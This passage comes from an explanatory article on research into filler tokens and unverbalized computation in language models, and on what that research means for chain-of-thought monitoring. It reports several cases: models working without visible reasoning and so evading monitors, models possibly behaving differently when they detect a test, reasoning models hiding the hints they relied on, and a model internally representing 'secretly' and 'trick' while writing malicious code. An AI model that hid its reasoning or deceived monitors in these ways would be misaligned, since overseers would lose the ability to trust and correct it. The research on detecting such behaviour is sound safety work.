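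Filler helped only if it came after the question, and very long filler helped less. On a task with one recalled number, filler made of scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less than ordered filler. The effect isn't universal among large models, since a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained a little on the letter task but nothing on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained for reasoning, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when researchers told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

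### What the model computes at the dots

The logit lens shows the recalled numbers at the filler positions. For tungsten and carbon, 74 would appear mainly at the first few dots and 6 at later ones. Their sum, 80, would then appear in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, both recalled numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. The model had usually retrieved the facts but failed to add them, which the wrong answer alone could not reveal.

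Brauer and colleagues also compared how DeepSeek V3 solves the equations under three conditions, with 500 problems in each:

- Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers.
- With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread over the dots.
- With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down.

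The depth argument predicts this result. The dots seem to give the model more positions for its ordinary single-pass computation, while written reasoning lets it start again from an intermediate result. The comparison doesn't explain why the extra positions help so much with a task whose steps depend on one another. One possibility is that a single position has enough layers but must handle too much information at once, so the extra positions make each step more reliable.

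To check whether the model uses what it computes at the dots, the researchers copied the stored keys and values at those positions from one addition problem into another. They used 500 pairs of problems, and the two problems in each pair shared one number but differed in the recalled fact. With 100 dots, copying moved the source problem's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 on average, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

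The same test on 409 pairs of equation problems raised the source answer from rank 236 to 15, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of cases. More often, the transplant produced a different wrong answer. The content of the dots affects the result but rarely determines it alone. The answer position can also attend directly to the original question, although it did so much less when dots were present.

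Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without labelled examples or training. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average reading over all problems to remove general bias, and combined the scores into a list of 50 tokens. The correct value was among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the model and task. When another language model interpreted the list, it recovered the correct value in 82–94% of cases.

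That second model could have guessed the values from the type of problem. The researchers tested this by removing the correct values from its list, and the results indicated that it had been selecting from values that were in the list. The method therefore works well on these tasks, but each task has a small number of clear intermediate values, which are easier to recognize in a list of tokens than a vague plan or a reason for a decision.

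### Recent reports from developers

Newer models seem to need written reasoning less often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect what the model is doing by reading what it writes.

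Lindsey says which direction both changes went but not how large they were, and refers readers to the companies' own reports for details. He uses the findings to explain why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to methods that inspect a model's internal activations directly.

The first finding probably applies to a publicly available model too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has additional safeguards that let Anthropic offer it to all users. The OpenAI comparison may already be out of date, because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* refers to system cards for a newer model, GPT-6.2.

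The two findings measure different things. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning can still write out reasoning that a reader can follow. A model's chain of thought could also become harder to monitor because it is shorter or leaves out reasons, even if the model is no better at solving problems without it.

The first change can still reduce what a monitor can rely on. Suppose an older model solves 80 of 100 problems with written reasoning and 30 without it, while a newer one solves 90 with it and 60 without it. If each model can also solve with written reasoning every problem it solves without it, the number of solved problems that require it has fallen from 50 to 30. Those are the problems where the text is most likely to contain the important steps. Other researchers cited by Brauer and colleagues argue that it is hard for models to evade monitors on tasks that require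 a chain of thought, unless they get significant help. Such tasks become a smaller share as models improve at working without text.

### From simple facts to oversight

Every forward pass normally includes unverbalized steps, so their presence alone isn't evidence of concealment. The harder problem for oversight is that different processes can produce the same output. In a test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, then chose between A and B by replying with a single letter. Before the reply, the lens showed "repeat" or "switch", depending on the outcome, and swapping the two representations reversed the choice. An answer of A doesn't reveal whether the model chose it because of the previous outcome or simply preferred A.

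How a model reaches its answer to a trivia question matters little as long as the answer is right. It matters more when people use an answer to predict what the model will do elsewhere. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a safety test might refuse it anywhere, or might refuse only because it has detected the test. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but in the second the model may behave differently in real use.

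But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", which broadly means taking the evaluation into account, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the test outputs were still informative about behavior in production.

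The depth argument is somewhat reassuring about long, complicated plans, because a plan with hundreds of steps that depend on one another won't fit into a single forward pass. The model has to put intermediate results into text or actions that others can observe. But the text may still omit an important influence. Brauer and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. In some settings they disclosed it less than 20% of the time, though the rates were much higher in others.

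A harmful motive may also need very few steps. When Anthropic researchers examined a model they knew was inclined to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens showed "secretly" and "trick". A model can write hundreds of lines of ordinary-looking code while a short internal decision determines what the code is for. The number of layers limits how much a model can work out without writing, but a decision that short can still stay out of the text.

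Internal methods could help detect such cases, but success on arithmetic isn't enough to show that they will. Brauer and colleagues knew which values to look for and could check them against the correct solution. Someone monitoring an AI agent often won't know which concepts to look for or have a correct answer to check them against. Methods that describe internal vectors in prose, such as natural language autoencoders, don't require a list of concepts in advance, but their descriptions can include made-up details. A useful test would be to plant different motives in models that give the same answers, then see whether people who haven't been told the motives can identify them from the internal vectors.
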